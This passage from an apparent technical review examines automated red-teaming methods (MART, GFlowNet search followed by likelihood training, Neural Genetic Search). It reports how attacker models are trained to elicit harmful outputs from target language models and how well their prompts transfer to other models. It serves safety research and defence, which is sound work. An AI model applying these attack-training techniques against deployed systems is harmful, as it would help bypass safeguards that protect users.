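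These results come from one small attacker, and the supervised runs made up to five passes through the data, while DeepMind's made one. But they suggest that a comparison between likelihood training and reinforcement learning means little without a description of the stored attack prompts, because those prompts affect both attackers when reinforcement learning starts from the supervised model.

### One round of MART

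In *MART* (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming), Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) repaired the target during the experiment, whereas DeepMind had left its target unchanged. The attacker and target both started as Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with ordinary training in following instructions. The researchers wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts by hand and used about 1,700 of them for training.

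MART's attacker does not write prompts from nothing. It receives one prompt and writes another like it, probably with the same subject and style. To teach it this, Ge and colleagues first trained it on pairs of handwritten prompts that matched in both respects. Each round then has six steps:

1. The attacker receives the successful prompts from the previous round (in the first round, the handwritten ones) and writes new prompts modelled on them.
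2. The target responds to every new prompt.
3. Two judges score every response, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. If the safety score is low, the prompt goes into the attacker's new store. If both scores are high, the response goes into the target's training set. Everything else drops out.
5. The attacker trains by likelihood on pairs, with an old successful prompt as the input and the new successful prompt that it led to as the output.
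6. The target trains by likelihood on its own good responses to the attacker's prompts.

Steps 2 and 3 need new responses and scores for every new prompt, but steps 5 and 6 don't. If the attacker writes n prompts and the target answers each k times, a round takes nk target responses and 2nk judge runs. Only half of those judge runs are for the attacker, which never uses the helpfulness score. Four rounds of the same size would take 4nk responses and 8nk judge runs.

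Some rounds required extra calls to the target. In the first round, too few of the target's responses were good enough to train on, so Ge and colleagues generated more with a safety instruction in front of the prompt. In the last round, they sampled several responses per prompt for the same purpose. These extra calls helped make the target safer but did not help train the attacker.

Supervised training repeated in this way is no longer purely offline. Within a round, the attacker learns from a fixed store of prompts, and the trained attacker then generates the store for the next round. The whole procedure is off-policy, and new data arrives in a few large batches instead of at every step. Fresh successes tighten the lower bound on the success rate, and in MART they also replace scores that became obsolete when the target was repaired.

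MART generates each new prompt from a particular old one, which helps variety because the attacker can't easily produce the same prompt for every input. But only successful prompts continue to the next round, which can reduce variety. If every variation on a handwritten prompt fails once, that line of prompts ends, and the attacker will return to the subject only by chance, even if a later version of the target has become weak there again.

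### Violation rates by round

Ge and colleagues measured the violation rate, which is the share of the target's responses that the safety judge classified as unsafe. They measured it on two fixed sets of test prompts, one they wrote by hand and a public one from Anthropic, and on the prompts the attacker generated in each round. The last row is the attacker's success rate.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
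|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's test set | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The target's violation rate on the handwritten test set fell by 84.7%. The judge that measured this fall had also chosen the training data, so the target may have learned to score well with that judge specifically. Human raters found a smaller fall, from 17.2% to 8.0%, or a little over half. On Anthropic's prompts, they found a fall from 12.1% to 4.9%. The target's helpfulness scores fell by 3–4% between the first and fourth rounds on one test set and hardly changed on another.

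It is harder to tell whether the attacker improved. Its success rate rose slightly between the first two rounds while the target became safer on both fixed sets, which suggests that the attacker was learning. The rate then fell by two-thirds. The target may have become robust, or the attacker may have stopped finding new attacks, but the table doesn't show which because both models changed at once. Testing the fourth attacker on the first target would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Tava avoids the problem by scoring every version of the attacker against an unchanged copy of the target.

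Ge and colleagues isolated the effect of training the attacker's parameters in one comparison, where they replaced the trained attacker with an untrained model that only saw examples in its instructions, as in DeepMind's few-shot method. The untrained model drew the fewest unsafe responses of all the methods they tried and improved the target least. Few-shot prompting had nearly matched likelihood training in DeepMind's experiment, so the advantage of training may depend on repeating it, or on the target becoming harder to attack. They also tested attacks from a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which succeeded most often in the first round but became much less effective after the target's first safety fine-tuning.

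The attacker's success rate also determines how many new prompts it must generate, on average, for each one stored as training data. If the threshold for storing a prompt matches the one in the table, that number, the reciprocal of the success rate, was about 3.4 in round 1, 3.1 in round 2, 4.9 in round 3 and 9.8 in round 4. Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4 because, with a success rate near 10%, it had become hard to collect enough training data for another round. They suspected that further progress would need human red-teamers or other attack methods.

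Later systems kept the alternating design. *SEAS* (2024) attacks the target and then updates both models using paired data. *MTSA* (2025) extends multi-round red-teaming to multi-turn conversations and uses MART as a baseline.

### What equal compute would have required

Neither experiment compared the two training methods at the same cost. Meta's didn't use reinforcement learning, which Ge and colleagues left for future work. DeepMind's used both methods, but the reinforcement-trained attackers received all the training the supervised attacker had, plus additional on-policy training. Their higher success rates show that the additional training helps, but not that it helps more than using the same number of calls to build a larger store of prompts or run a second round of sampling and likelihood training.

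DeepMind's search and its reinforcement learning could have used very different numbers of target responses. The search used 500,000. Reinforcement learning had an effective batch size of 16, so it would have needed 31,250 steps to use as many, assuming one response per question. A fair test would have given plain Gopher 500,000 target responses for reinforcement learning, with no store. It would also have compared attackers at the same level of variety, since a developer can raise an attacker's success rate by lowering α, which reduces variety.

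*ProofOptimizer* (2025), a paper on training models to shorten formal mathematical proofs, offers a somewhat closer comparison from outside red-teaming. It compares three rounds of sampling, filtering and supervised training with two such rounds followed by online reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-trained model did better when each model had one attempt per proof. The supervised model did better when each had 32 attempts and only the best one counted, because reinforcement learning had made the other model's attempts less varied. Red-teamers usually sample many prompts, so the second measure may be more relevant to them. This comparison did not equalise compute either.

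*Echo Chamber* (2025) compares the two approaches on mathematics problems with a 150-million-parameter model and a roughly equal number of training samples. Three supervised rounds, each restarting from the original model, performed worse than PPO, though the paper suggests that restarting may help preserve variety. The supervised method's sample count included only the correct, de-duplicated solutions used for training. It omitted failed attempts, each of which would also require a target response and a judge run in red-teaming. At DeepMind's initial success rate, the count would omit 26 of every 27 attempts.

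## The two-stage experiment: GFlowNet search, then likelihood training

DeepMind's and Meta's experiments left open whether likelihood training on stored prompts can compete with on-policy reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues (2024, presented at ICLR 2025) tested both on the same targets with the same small attacker, GPT-2. The methods they compared include two on-policy methods and their own two-stage method. In theirs, GFlowNet fine-tuning searches for prompts that work, and likelihood training then teaches a new copy of the initial attacker to write similar ones.

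### The reward in the first stage

GFlowNet fine-tuning tries to make the probability of each prompt proportional to its reward. Lee and colleagues define the reward as a product:

R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

Here s(x) is the judge's score for the prompt x, and p_ref(x) is, as before, the probability that the initial attacker writes x. The second factor favours natural-sounding text, as the KL penalty did in the earlier formulas. β and γ are *temperatures*, and lowering either gives its factor more weight.

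To compute s(x), the algorithm samples five responses to the prompt from the target, and the judge gives each one a probability of being harmful. The algorithm averages the logarithms of these probabilities, so s(x) is their geometric mean. A single refusal lowers it sharply. For example, four responses scored at 0.9 and one at 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a geometric mean of 0.37. Prompts that work every time therefore earn a higher reward than those that work four times out of five.

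If γ is 1, the ideal attacker writes each prompt with probability p_ref(x) · s(x)^(1/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards over all prompts. This is the penalised optimum derived earlier, with log s(x) as the reward and β as the penalty weight λ. GFlowNet fine-tuning and penalised reinforcement learning can therefore have the same optimal attacker, although they train it differently.

β has a large effect on how often the ideal attacker writes each prompt. In the earlier toy case, prompts A to D had scores of 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. With β = 1 and γ = 1, the ideal attacker writes them with probabilities of about 0.07, 0.43, 0.32 and 0.17. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are about 0, 0.20, 0.43 and 0.37. With β = 0.01, the attacker shows mode collapse and writes D 99% of the time.

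### Trajectory balance

The first stage minimises a loss called *trajectory balance*, where the trajectory is the sequence of tokens that makes up a prompt. For a single prompt the loss is

L(x) = (log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

which is zero exactly when p(x) = R(x)/Z. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the algorithm treats log Z as one more parameter and learns it together with the attacker's.

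In the toy case with β = 0.1, Z is about 0.162. Prompt C has a reward of 0.070, and the initial attacker writes it with probability 0.2. The bracket is log(0.162 × 0.2 / 0.070), or about −0.77, so the update makes C more probable. For B the bracket is +0.41, so the update makes B less probable even though B works, because the initial attacker already writes it too often for its reward. Each prompt has a probability at which its loss is zero, and a successful prompt stops gaining probability once it reaches that level.

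The policy gradient is an average over prompts written by the current attacker, so old samples need importance weights. Trajectory balance sets a condition that must hold for each prompt separately, whichever model wrote it. The algorithm can therefore compute the loss without any correction on a prompt from the replay buffer, or on one sampled from the attacker with extra randomness. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) follows Lee and colleagues in adding a prompt to the buffer only if it differs enough from those already there. It requires a cosine similarity below 0.4, which stops rewordings of one successful prompt from filling the buffer.

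The method is vulnerable to errors in the learned value of Z. If the value is too low, the bracket tends to be negative, and the updates raise the probability of prompts in general, including bad ones. If it is too high, the updates lower the probability of good prompts too. Kwon and colleagues identify these errors as a main source of unstable training and mode collapse, and noisy scores make the problem worse. The target's responses vary between attempts, and judges sometimes give gibberish a harm score of 0.2 or 0.3, which can look like progress when the target refuses nearly everything.

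### Why Lee and colleagues added a second stage

GFlowNet fine-tuning alone achieved a high success rate and produced varied prompts against two targets without safety fine-tuning, Dolly-v2-7b and a version of GPT-2. Its success rate dropped sharply against three targets with safety fine-tuning, Gemma-2b-it, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues suspect that the reward had become too sparse. When a target refuses almost everything, few prompts in a batch score well, and the attacker probably learns mostly from the other factor, p_ref(x), which does not measure harm.

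The balance between the two factors was also hard to set. Lee and colleagues give three example prompts with high judge scores, between 0.94 and 0.99. Their log-probabilities under the initial attacker are −83, −88 and −26. With γ = 1, the third prompt's reward is more than 10²⁴ times the first's, although both are grammatical sentences and the target complies with both. An attacker that matched these rewards would almost never write the first. Raising γ to 10 would reduce the ratio to about 300 but would also weaken the protection against gibberish. Lowering β doesn't help either, because it pushes the attacker towards odd strings that happen to get high scores from the judge.

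The second stage replaces this steep reward with two cut-offs:

1. During the first stage, the algorithm saves every prompt the attacker samples, with its judge score and its log-probability under the initial attacker.
2. Afterwards it keeps the prompts with a judge score above 0.7 and a log-probability above −100.
3. It discards the trained attacker and goes back to the initial one.
4. It trains that attacker by likelihood on the prompts it kept.

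All three example prompts pass both cut-offs, and from then on they count equally. The filter removes most gibberish but doesn't rank the prompts that remain. Lee and colleagues call the step smoothing, and it takes under 5% of the total training time.

### Results on Gemma-2b-it and on other targets

For the main comparison, Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. They drew 1,024 prompts from each attacker, ran them on Gemma-2b-it and ten other targets, and averaged the results over five training runs. They used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge.

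The two on-policy methods were REINFORCE, which applies the policy gradient in its plainest form, and PPO with the novelty rewards that Hong and colleagues introduced to prevent collapse. There were also two simple baselines. One was few-shot prompting with five known attack prompts. The other was likelihood training on 3,003 attack prompts from public collections, with no search at all. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the eleven targets:

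| Method | Gemma-2b-it (training target) | Gemma-1.1-2b-it | Llama-2-70b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 18.31 | 17.47 | 7.71 | 20.34 | 25.48 |
| Likelihood training, public prompts | 3.94 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 2.08 | 6.26 |
| REINFORCE | 98.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.81 |
| PPO with novelty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.57 | 12.28 | 4.59 | 13.21 | 43.64 |
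| GFlowNet, then likelihood training | 85.16 | 77.16 | 22.94 | 52.01 | 66.63 |

The first stage alone produced a poor attacker. It did worse on its training target than few-shot prompting, which involves no training. After the second stage, the success rate was more than seven times as high.

In the table, likelihood training on public prompts gave 3.94%, while likelihood training on prompts from the GFlowNet search gave 85.16%. The attacker model and the objective were the same, so most of the difference presumably comes from the stored prompts, as in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment. The public prompts ask for harmful things, but nobody had selected them for getting Gemma-2b-it to comply.

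REINFORCE achieved the highest success rate on the training target by writing almost the same prompt every time. Nine of the ten other targets never gave a harmful response to that prompt, while Mistral-7b-instruct did so in 90.81% of cases. We would expect such extremes from a single prompt, because it either works on a target or doesn't. A developer would have learned about only one weakness in Gemma-2b-it from a full on-policy training run.

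The two-stage attacker had the best transfer rate on every target except Mistral, with rates between 22.94% and 77.16% across the ten. It did best on close relatives of the training target and worst on the Llama-2 models. Lee and colleagues could improve on direct transfer by re-scoring the stored prompts on the new target and repeating the second stage. They also trained an attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat and ran its prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o, where 65% succeeded. That is slightly more than the 62.71% that succeeded on Llama-2-7b-chat itself, so the training target must have been at least as hard to attack as the much more capable commercial model.

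All these targets date from 2024 or earlier, and the attacker, GPT-2, has only 124 million parameters. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with the larger Llama-3.2-1B, the two-stage method's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 81.05% to 92.71%, with almost no change in cosine distance (0.829 and 0.833). The method therefore still works with a larger attacker, but the ranking of the methods may change. With GPT-2 as the attacker, PPO with novelty found no successful attacks on Gemma-2b-it. In Kwon and colleagues' later tests, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker and a different target, plain PPO had a success rate above 90%, though it produced very few distinct attacks.

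### How a copy can outperform the model that found its data

An attacker trained only to imitate the first stage's prompts succeeds seven times as often as the first-stage attacker because it imitates only the prompts that pass a filter. The filter selects prompts for the store using scores already computed during the search, so nearly all the stored prompts can work even when the search usually fails. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the store held 9,021 prompts. With the settings described earlier, the first stage writes about 320,000 new prompts, so the filter would have kept fewer than 3% of them.

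The store also includes prompts from the whole search, during which the first-stage attacker passes through thousands of versions. The 11.57% success rate is for the last version only. If an early version found a group of working prompts that later updates made rare, those prompts are still in the store.

Restarting removes any damage the first stage did to the attacker. Thousands of updates on noisy scores with a badly estimated Z can leave the attacker worse than it was at the start, and training the same parameters further would carry over some of that damage.

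The last reason is the change from a steep reward to equal weights. With trajectory balance, the attacker has to reproduce differences in reward of many orders of magnitude, among failures as well as successes, while in likelihood training it only has to make the stored prompts probable. Kwon and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. With their 1.5-billion-parameter attacker, GFlowNet fine-tuning found 14 distinct successful attacks when the reward included the factor p_ref(x). When they replaced that factor with a cut-off on log-probability, as the second stage does, it found 65. With no control on fluency, the attacker began producing gibberish and found no successful attacks.

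Lee and colleagues' main comparison changes all of these things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributes. One useful extra test would have been to continue likelihood training from the first-stage attacker instead of restarting. Another would have been to filter only that attacker's final prompts.

The earlier lower bound on the success rate explains why imitation should help at all, but it also applied to DeepMind's supervised attacker, which had a store twice as large and reached only 8.7%. DeepMind trained its attacker lightly and added a question to the store after one offensive answer, while Lee and colleagues required a high score over five responses.

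The second attacker probably does more than repeat stored prompts. Every stored prompt scored above 0.7 and a success in the test needs only 0.5, so an attacker that only repeated them would succeed almost every time. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the second attacker failed 37% of the time. Some of these failures may be stored prompts that scored high by chance during the search, but most are probably new sentences that resemble stored ones and don't work. It is harder to infer how many of the successes are new sentences, which matters to a developer because a repeated prompt adds nothing to the store.

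### Temperature and the choice of search method

To test how much the second stage reduces the sensitivity to β, Lee and colleagues repeated both stages with β set from 0.01 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01, and also to 1. The first-stage attackers showed a steep trade-off between success rate and variety. Some succeeded often but wrote similar prompts, while others wrote varied prompts that mostly failed. After the second stage, attackers kept both their success rate and their variety across the range. This helps in practice because nobody knows the right β for a new target in advance, and finding it by trial would take several full searches.

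The sweep fits the explanation above. Changing β changes which prompts the search concentrates on, but the filter applies the same cut-offs to every prompt. As long as the search finds enough working prompts of different kinds, how often the first-stage attacker writes each one matters less.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether another search could fill the store. They replaced the GFlowNet stage with PPO plus novelty on Llama-2-7b-chat:

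| Search | Prompts that passed the filter | Success rate after likelihood training | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with novelty | 0 | 0% (no second stage possible) | 0.85 |
| GFlowNet | 9,021 | 62.71% | 0.68 |

They conclude that a search which seeks variety, such as GFlowNet fine-tuning, is crucial, but the result doesn't support a claim that strong. The PPO search found no usable prompts, so the experiment never trained an attacker on PPO's successes. It shows only that one setting of PPO with a very small attacker failed on one difficult target. PPO with novelty did find some working prompts against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and running the comparison there would have tested whether likelihood training needs a GFlowNet search or can use any search that finds working prompts.

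The PPO attacker's prompts were more varied, but none of them worked. The GFlowNet attacker's prompts may be less varied than their distance of 0.68 suggests, since Yun and colleagues later showed examples in which the GFlowNet approach had converged on a single category of harm.

### Safety fine-tuning with the prompts

Lee and colleagues also tested how well each method's prompts serve to repair the target. They took 1,024 prompts from each method, told Gemma-2b-it to refuse them, and used the resulting refusals as training data. This gave a separately repaired target for each method. They then attacked every repaired target with every method's prompts. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the untreated target for comparison:

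| Prompts used for the repair | Few-shot attacks | GFlowNet first-stage attacks | Two-stage attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated target) | 18.31 | 11.57 | 85.16 |
| Public prompts, likelihood training | 18.50 | 11.93 | 92.27 |
| Few-shot prompting | 15.18 | 10.82 | 82.50 |
| REINFORCE | 17.21 | 11.09 | 81.07 |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 17.68 | 11.13 | 88.07 |
| GFlowNet, then likelihood training | 1.68 | 0.74 | 3.75 |

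Only the two-stage prompts repaired the target substantially. They protected it against attacks from the other methods as well as from the two-stage attacker. The two-stage attacker still succeeded against every other repaired target at least 81% of the time.

At the success rates given earlier, about 1,008 of REINFORCE's 1,024 prompts would have worked on the untreated target, compared with about 872 of the two-stage attacker's. But REINFORCE's prompts were nearly identical, and the target learned to refuse only one request. This suggests that developers should consider the variety of an attacker's prompts as well as their success rate.

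The row for the first stage is harder to interpret. Only about 118 of those 1,024 prompts would have worked, so that target was mostly trained to refuse requests it already refused. The repair may have been weak because too few prompts worked or because the working prompts were too similar. Lee and colleagues could have separated these explanations by giving each method the same number of successful prompts.

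A target can also become safer by refusing too much. Lee and colleagues checked that the repaired model's scores hardly changed on six standard tasks from a public leaderboard. These tasks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they would probably not reveal whether the model had started refusing harmless requests that sound like the training prompts. The risk seems real because two-stage prompts are designed to be natural sentences.

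Some of the paper's baseline figures are inconsistent. In the defence results, the two GFlowNet attacks have the same success rates on the target repaired with PPO's prompts as on the untreated target, to the second decimal place. Yet REINFORCE's success rate is 0% on the repaired target and 98.45% on the untreated one. The same row gives 18.31% for the supervised baseline and 0.39% for few-shot prompting, which look swapped. The supervised figure would then be 0.39%, but the transfer results give 3.94%, so one of them may have a misplaced decimal point. The REINFORCE discrepancy is the most serious because it would move the method from first place to joint last on the training target. If 0% were right, REINFORCE's prompts would have been useless for the repair, and the comparison above would provide little evidence about variety. The figures for the two GFlowNet attackers agree, so the gain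 from the second stage doesn't depend on which REINFORCE figure is right.

### Judge errors in the store

In the experiments on Gemma and Llama, Llama-Guard provided the reward during the search, scored the prompts for the filter, and determined which ones succeeded in the final test. An attacker that had learned to exploit Llama-Guard's mistakes would therefore look as good as one that had found real faults. In a test Lee and colleagues ran with a weaker judge, the attacker did learn to write prompts that triggered the judge's false positives.

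All methods that learn from a judge run this risk, but in the second stage a false positive that passes the filter stays in the store uncorrected, as a lucky score does. If the false positives share a feature, such as a topic or a phrase that the judge reacts to, the attacker learns that feature too and generates more false positives.

The share of false positives in the store rises as the target gets safer. Suppose that 10% of the prompts in a search work, and that the judge passes all of them but also wrongly passes 1% of the rest. About 8% of the store is then false positives. With the same judge, that share rises to about half if only 1% of the prompts work, and to about nine-tenths if 0.1% do. A developer who uses the method on a well-defended target therefore needs a much more accurate judge than these early experiments did, or a second judge that checks the store before training starts.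 For a store of a few thousand prompts, that check takes little compute, and people could read a sample.

The transfer results partly reduce this doubt, because a prompt that works on several independently trained targets is more likely to be a real attack. But Llama-Guard takes both the prompt and the response as input, so if a harmful-sounding prompt alone raises its score, refusals from any target might count as successes.

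### A larger attacker at Turkcell

In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026), Ozcam, Onen and colleagues at the telecommunications company Turkcell and Yıldız Technical University applied the procedure to newer models. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the attacker, Gemma3-4B as the target and Qwen3Guard-8B as the judge. They first trained the attacker on known attack prompts with supervised fine-tuning. They found Lee and colleagues' collection repetitive and weighted towards hate speech, so they removed near-duplicates, which left 2,500 prompts, and added 600 of their own designed to manipulate the model.

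| Training | Success rate | Average judge score | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised practice only | 8% | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Supervised practice, GFlowNet, likelihood training | 79% | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Success and variety both rose, which is encouraging because raising one usually lowers the other. Success means an average score above 0.5 over five responses. The result suggests that the procedure isn't limited to GPT-2 and the targets of 2024.

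This result doesn't show how much the second stage contributed, because Ozcam and colleagues didn't report an attacker that stopped after the GFlowNet stage. A 1.7-billion-parameter attacker might have reached 79% without likelihood training. Kwon and colleagues ran Lee and colleagues' code with a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker and obtained a success rate of 93.75% from GFlowNet fine-tuning alone. Their target was smaller, with 1.5 billion parameters, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the first-stage failure that motivated likelihood training may be partly due to the use of very small attackers.

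Ozcam and colleagues also trained attackers that write in Turkish. These succeeded more often on Gemma3-4B than the English attackers, but their prompts were less varied. When the researchers ran both sets of prompts on Gemma3-12B, a larger model from the same family, the success rate of the Turkish prompts fell substantially, while that of the English prompts stayed high. The researchers attribute the drop to the lower variety, which would fit REINFORCE's transfer failures. The larger model may instead be better defended in Turkish, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

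Changing the judge to LlamaGuard3-8B made the English attacker succeed less often and write more varied prompts, but made the Turkish attacker succeed more often and write less varied ones. A reported success rate for this procedure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

### Sampling from the finished attacker

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) reused the two-stage procedure in *Neural Genetic Search in Discrete Spaces* to study how much the sampling method matters once an attacker is trained. They trained GPT-2 against Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Llama-Guard-3 as the judge, and then kept GPT-2's parameters fixed.

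With normal sampling, the attacker's prompts had an average judge score of 0.59 and a cosine distance of 0.84. When Kim and colleagues halved the sampling temperature, which makes the attacker choose its most probable tokens more often, the score rose to 0.79 and the distance fell to 0.77. Beam search, which looks for the most probable prompts with almost no randomness, reached 0.99 with a distance of only 0.21. So a developer can substantially change the balance between success and variety without training the attacker further. Comparisons such as Lee and colleagues' would be more convincing if the researchers adjusted each attacker's sampling until all the attackers produced equally varied prompts.

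Neural Genetic Search is a further option. It starts with a population of prompts from the attacker and repeatedly selects pairs that rank well for judge score and novelty. The attacker then writes a new prompt using only tokens that occur in either member of the pair, except that the algorithm lifts this restriction at random about once in a hundred tokens. The new prompts compete for places in the population. The selection depends on judge scores, so this search needs the target and the judge while it runs, unlike ordinary sampling. The table gives average judge scores, not success rates:

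| Target | Ordinary sampling | Neural Genetic Search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (training target) | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The middle column tests Lee and colleagues' transfer results on newer targets, and the results are much less favourable. With ordinary sampling, the two-stage attacker scored close to zero on Gemma-2-9b-it and phi-4. The training target made a difference, though. An attacker that Kim and colleagues trained against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.18 on Gemma-2-9b-it and 0.25 on phi-4, even though its score on its own training target was slightly lower, at 0.53.

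Fresh scores helped most where transfer was weak. The genetic search nearly tripled the average on phi-4, and it raised the average from 0.25 to 0.51 with the attacker trained against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An attacker trained on one target's successes can apparently still write prompts that work on another target, but too rarely for ordinary sampling to find many.

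## What the second stage saves when targets change

An attacker trained on one target's successes often does badly on another target, so a developer with several targets would ideally train an attacker for each. The expense depends on how much of the work has to be repeated. Lee and colleagues timed their methods on an A100 graphics processor, with GPT-2 as the attacker and Llama-2-7b-chat as the target:

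| Method | Time | In hours | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 5 days 7 h 24 min | 127.4 | 77.73 GB |
| PPO with novelty | 4 days 7 h 22 min | 103.4 | 79.87 GB |
| GFlowNet (first stage) | 1 day 17 h 37 min | 41.6 | 77.73 GB |
| Likelihood training (second stage) | 1 h 58 min | 2.0 | 37.25 GB |

The second stage alone took about one sixty-fifth of REINFORCE's time. The comparison for a first target should include both stages, because likelihood training can't start until the first stage has collected the prompts. Together they took 43.6 hours, about a third of REINFORCE's 127.4.

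All of the time saved comes from the search. Likelihood training adds two hours, which is worthwhile given how much better the attacker becomes. The GFlowNet search is faster partly because its replay buffer supplies about half of each batch. If REINFORCE used the same batch size and number of steps, this would make the GFlowNet search twice as fast, but it is three times as fast. Longer responses or differences in the code may account for the rest. PPO finished a day before REINFORCE although both are on-policy, so the choice of algorithm and its implementation also matter.

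The table also gives the time for complete runs, not the time each method needs to reach a given quality. REINFORCE ended up repeating a single prompt, which it may have found long before the fifth day. If so, stopping early would have saved time.

### Calls and memory

Because hours depend on the hardware, it is also useful to compare the number of calls to the target and judge. As calculated earlier from the published settings, the first stage's 5,000 steps use about 1.6 million target responses and the same number of judge runs. The second stage runs for 1,000 steps with 2,048 prompts each and uses no target responses or judge runs.

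The second stage processed more prompts than the first, about 2 million compared with 640,000, but it processed each one almost 70 times faster. A first-stage step took about 30 seconds for 128 prompts, while a second-stage step took about 7 seconds for 2,048.

The second stage uses less memory for a similar reason. The search needs the target and the judge, each with about 7 billion parameters, as well as the attacker. The second stage needs only GPT-2, which takes up about 2 GB including everything the training algorithm stores alongside it. Most of the second stage's 37 GB presumably holds intermediate results for the very large batch, and a developer could reduce this amount by processing the batch in smaller pieces. Even without that change, the second stage fits on a 40 GB processor, while the three other methods nearly fill an 80 GB one.

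### Memorisation after 227 passes

For Llama-2-7b-chat, the store held 9,021 prompts. The attacker trains on 2,048,000 prompts in total during the second stage, so each stored prompt is used about 227 times. DeepMind's supervised attacker trained on each question once, and Srivastava and colleagues' GPT-2 Large attackers did so at most five times.

With that much repetition, the attacker might memorise the stored prompts and recite them. The usual measures wouldn't reveal this, because the stored prompts work and differ from one another, so the success rate and cosine distance would both be high. The attacker's 37% failure rate on Llama-2-7b-chat, mentioned earlier, is at least evidence against complete memorisation.

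Research on repetition in other kinds of training gives mixed guidance. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that models tend to memorise and overfit beyond a certain number of repetitions, and cites the language model SmolLM2, for which the benefit of repeated mathematics data levelled off early, at around ten passes. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that much more repetition can help. They trained models on written-out solutions to problems, always with 51,200 updates, but divided these differently between the number of examples and the number of passes. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions:

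| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

All three models improved greatly with the first few repetitions of their training examples. After that, Olmo3-7B stayed level, while the two Qwen models got worse, the smaller one badly. Improvement stopped at about the point where a model could predict nearly every token of its training examples. Something other than repetition may have caused the later decline, because the models trained with the most repetitions also had the fewest examples.

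Lee and colleagues' second stage makes only 1,000 updates in the 227 passes shown in this table, because each batch is nearly a quarter the size of the store. Kopiczko and colleagues updated the model after every example, so their 128 passes over 400 examples took 51,200 updates. The 227 passes therefore don't show that Lee and colleagues trained for too long, since the number of passes alone is a poor measure of how thoroughly the attacker has learned the prompts.

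The benefit of repetition may not carry over either. Much of Olmo3-7B's gain came from learning to finish its answers. After one pass, 24% of them ended before the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32. An attacker that writes one sentence hardly has this problem. More importantly, a model that has memorised its worked solutions is still tested on new questions, which it can't answer by copying. GPT-2 writes attack prompts without any input, so it can do well in the test by copying.

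Kopiczko and colleagues recommend stopping when the model's top prediction matches almost every training token. This rule wouldn't work for such an attacker because the stored prompts have no text before them, so the model's single top prediction for the first word can match only the prompts that begin with that word. A more direct check would be to draw, say, 1,024 prompts from the attacker at intervals during training, remove those that closely match a stored prompt, and run the rest on the target. At five responses per prompt, each check would take at most 5,120 responses, about 0.3% of the number used in the search.

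### Adapting the attacker to another target

The second stage can be repeated without the first. When a new target arrives, the developer still has the prompts from the old search, and only their scores are out of date. Lee and colleagues adapt the attacker as follows:

1. Run the stored prompts on the new target and let the judge score the responses.
2. Keep the prompts that pass both cut-offs, using the new judge scores and the old log-probabilities. The log-probabilities come from the initial attacker, which hasn't changed.
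3. Train a fresh copy of the initial attacker on those prompts by likelihood.

Starting again from the initial attacker matters because the attacker trained for the old target has learned to write many prompts that the new target refuses. Likelihood training has no direct way to make it stop writing them.

Lee and colleagues tested the procedure with the prompts from their search against Gemma-2b-it. They adapted the attacker to five other targets, on which the original attacker had these success rates without any adaptation:

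| New target | Direct transfer |
|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 77.16% |
| Gemma-7b-it | 67.84% |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 61.94% |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | 29.98% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 27.39% |

They report that adaptation raised success rates significantly, but they show the new rates only in a bar chart. The gain matters most for the two Llama models, because the attacker already succeeds 77% of the time against Gemma-1.1-2b-it, a revision of the original target, and has little room to improve there. A full search against Llama-2-7b-chat, which takes two days of computing, produced an attacker with a 62.71% success rate. Direct transfer falls about 35 points short of that, and the value of adaptation depends on how much of the gap it closes.

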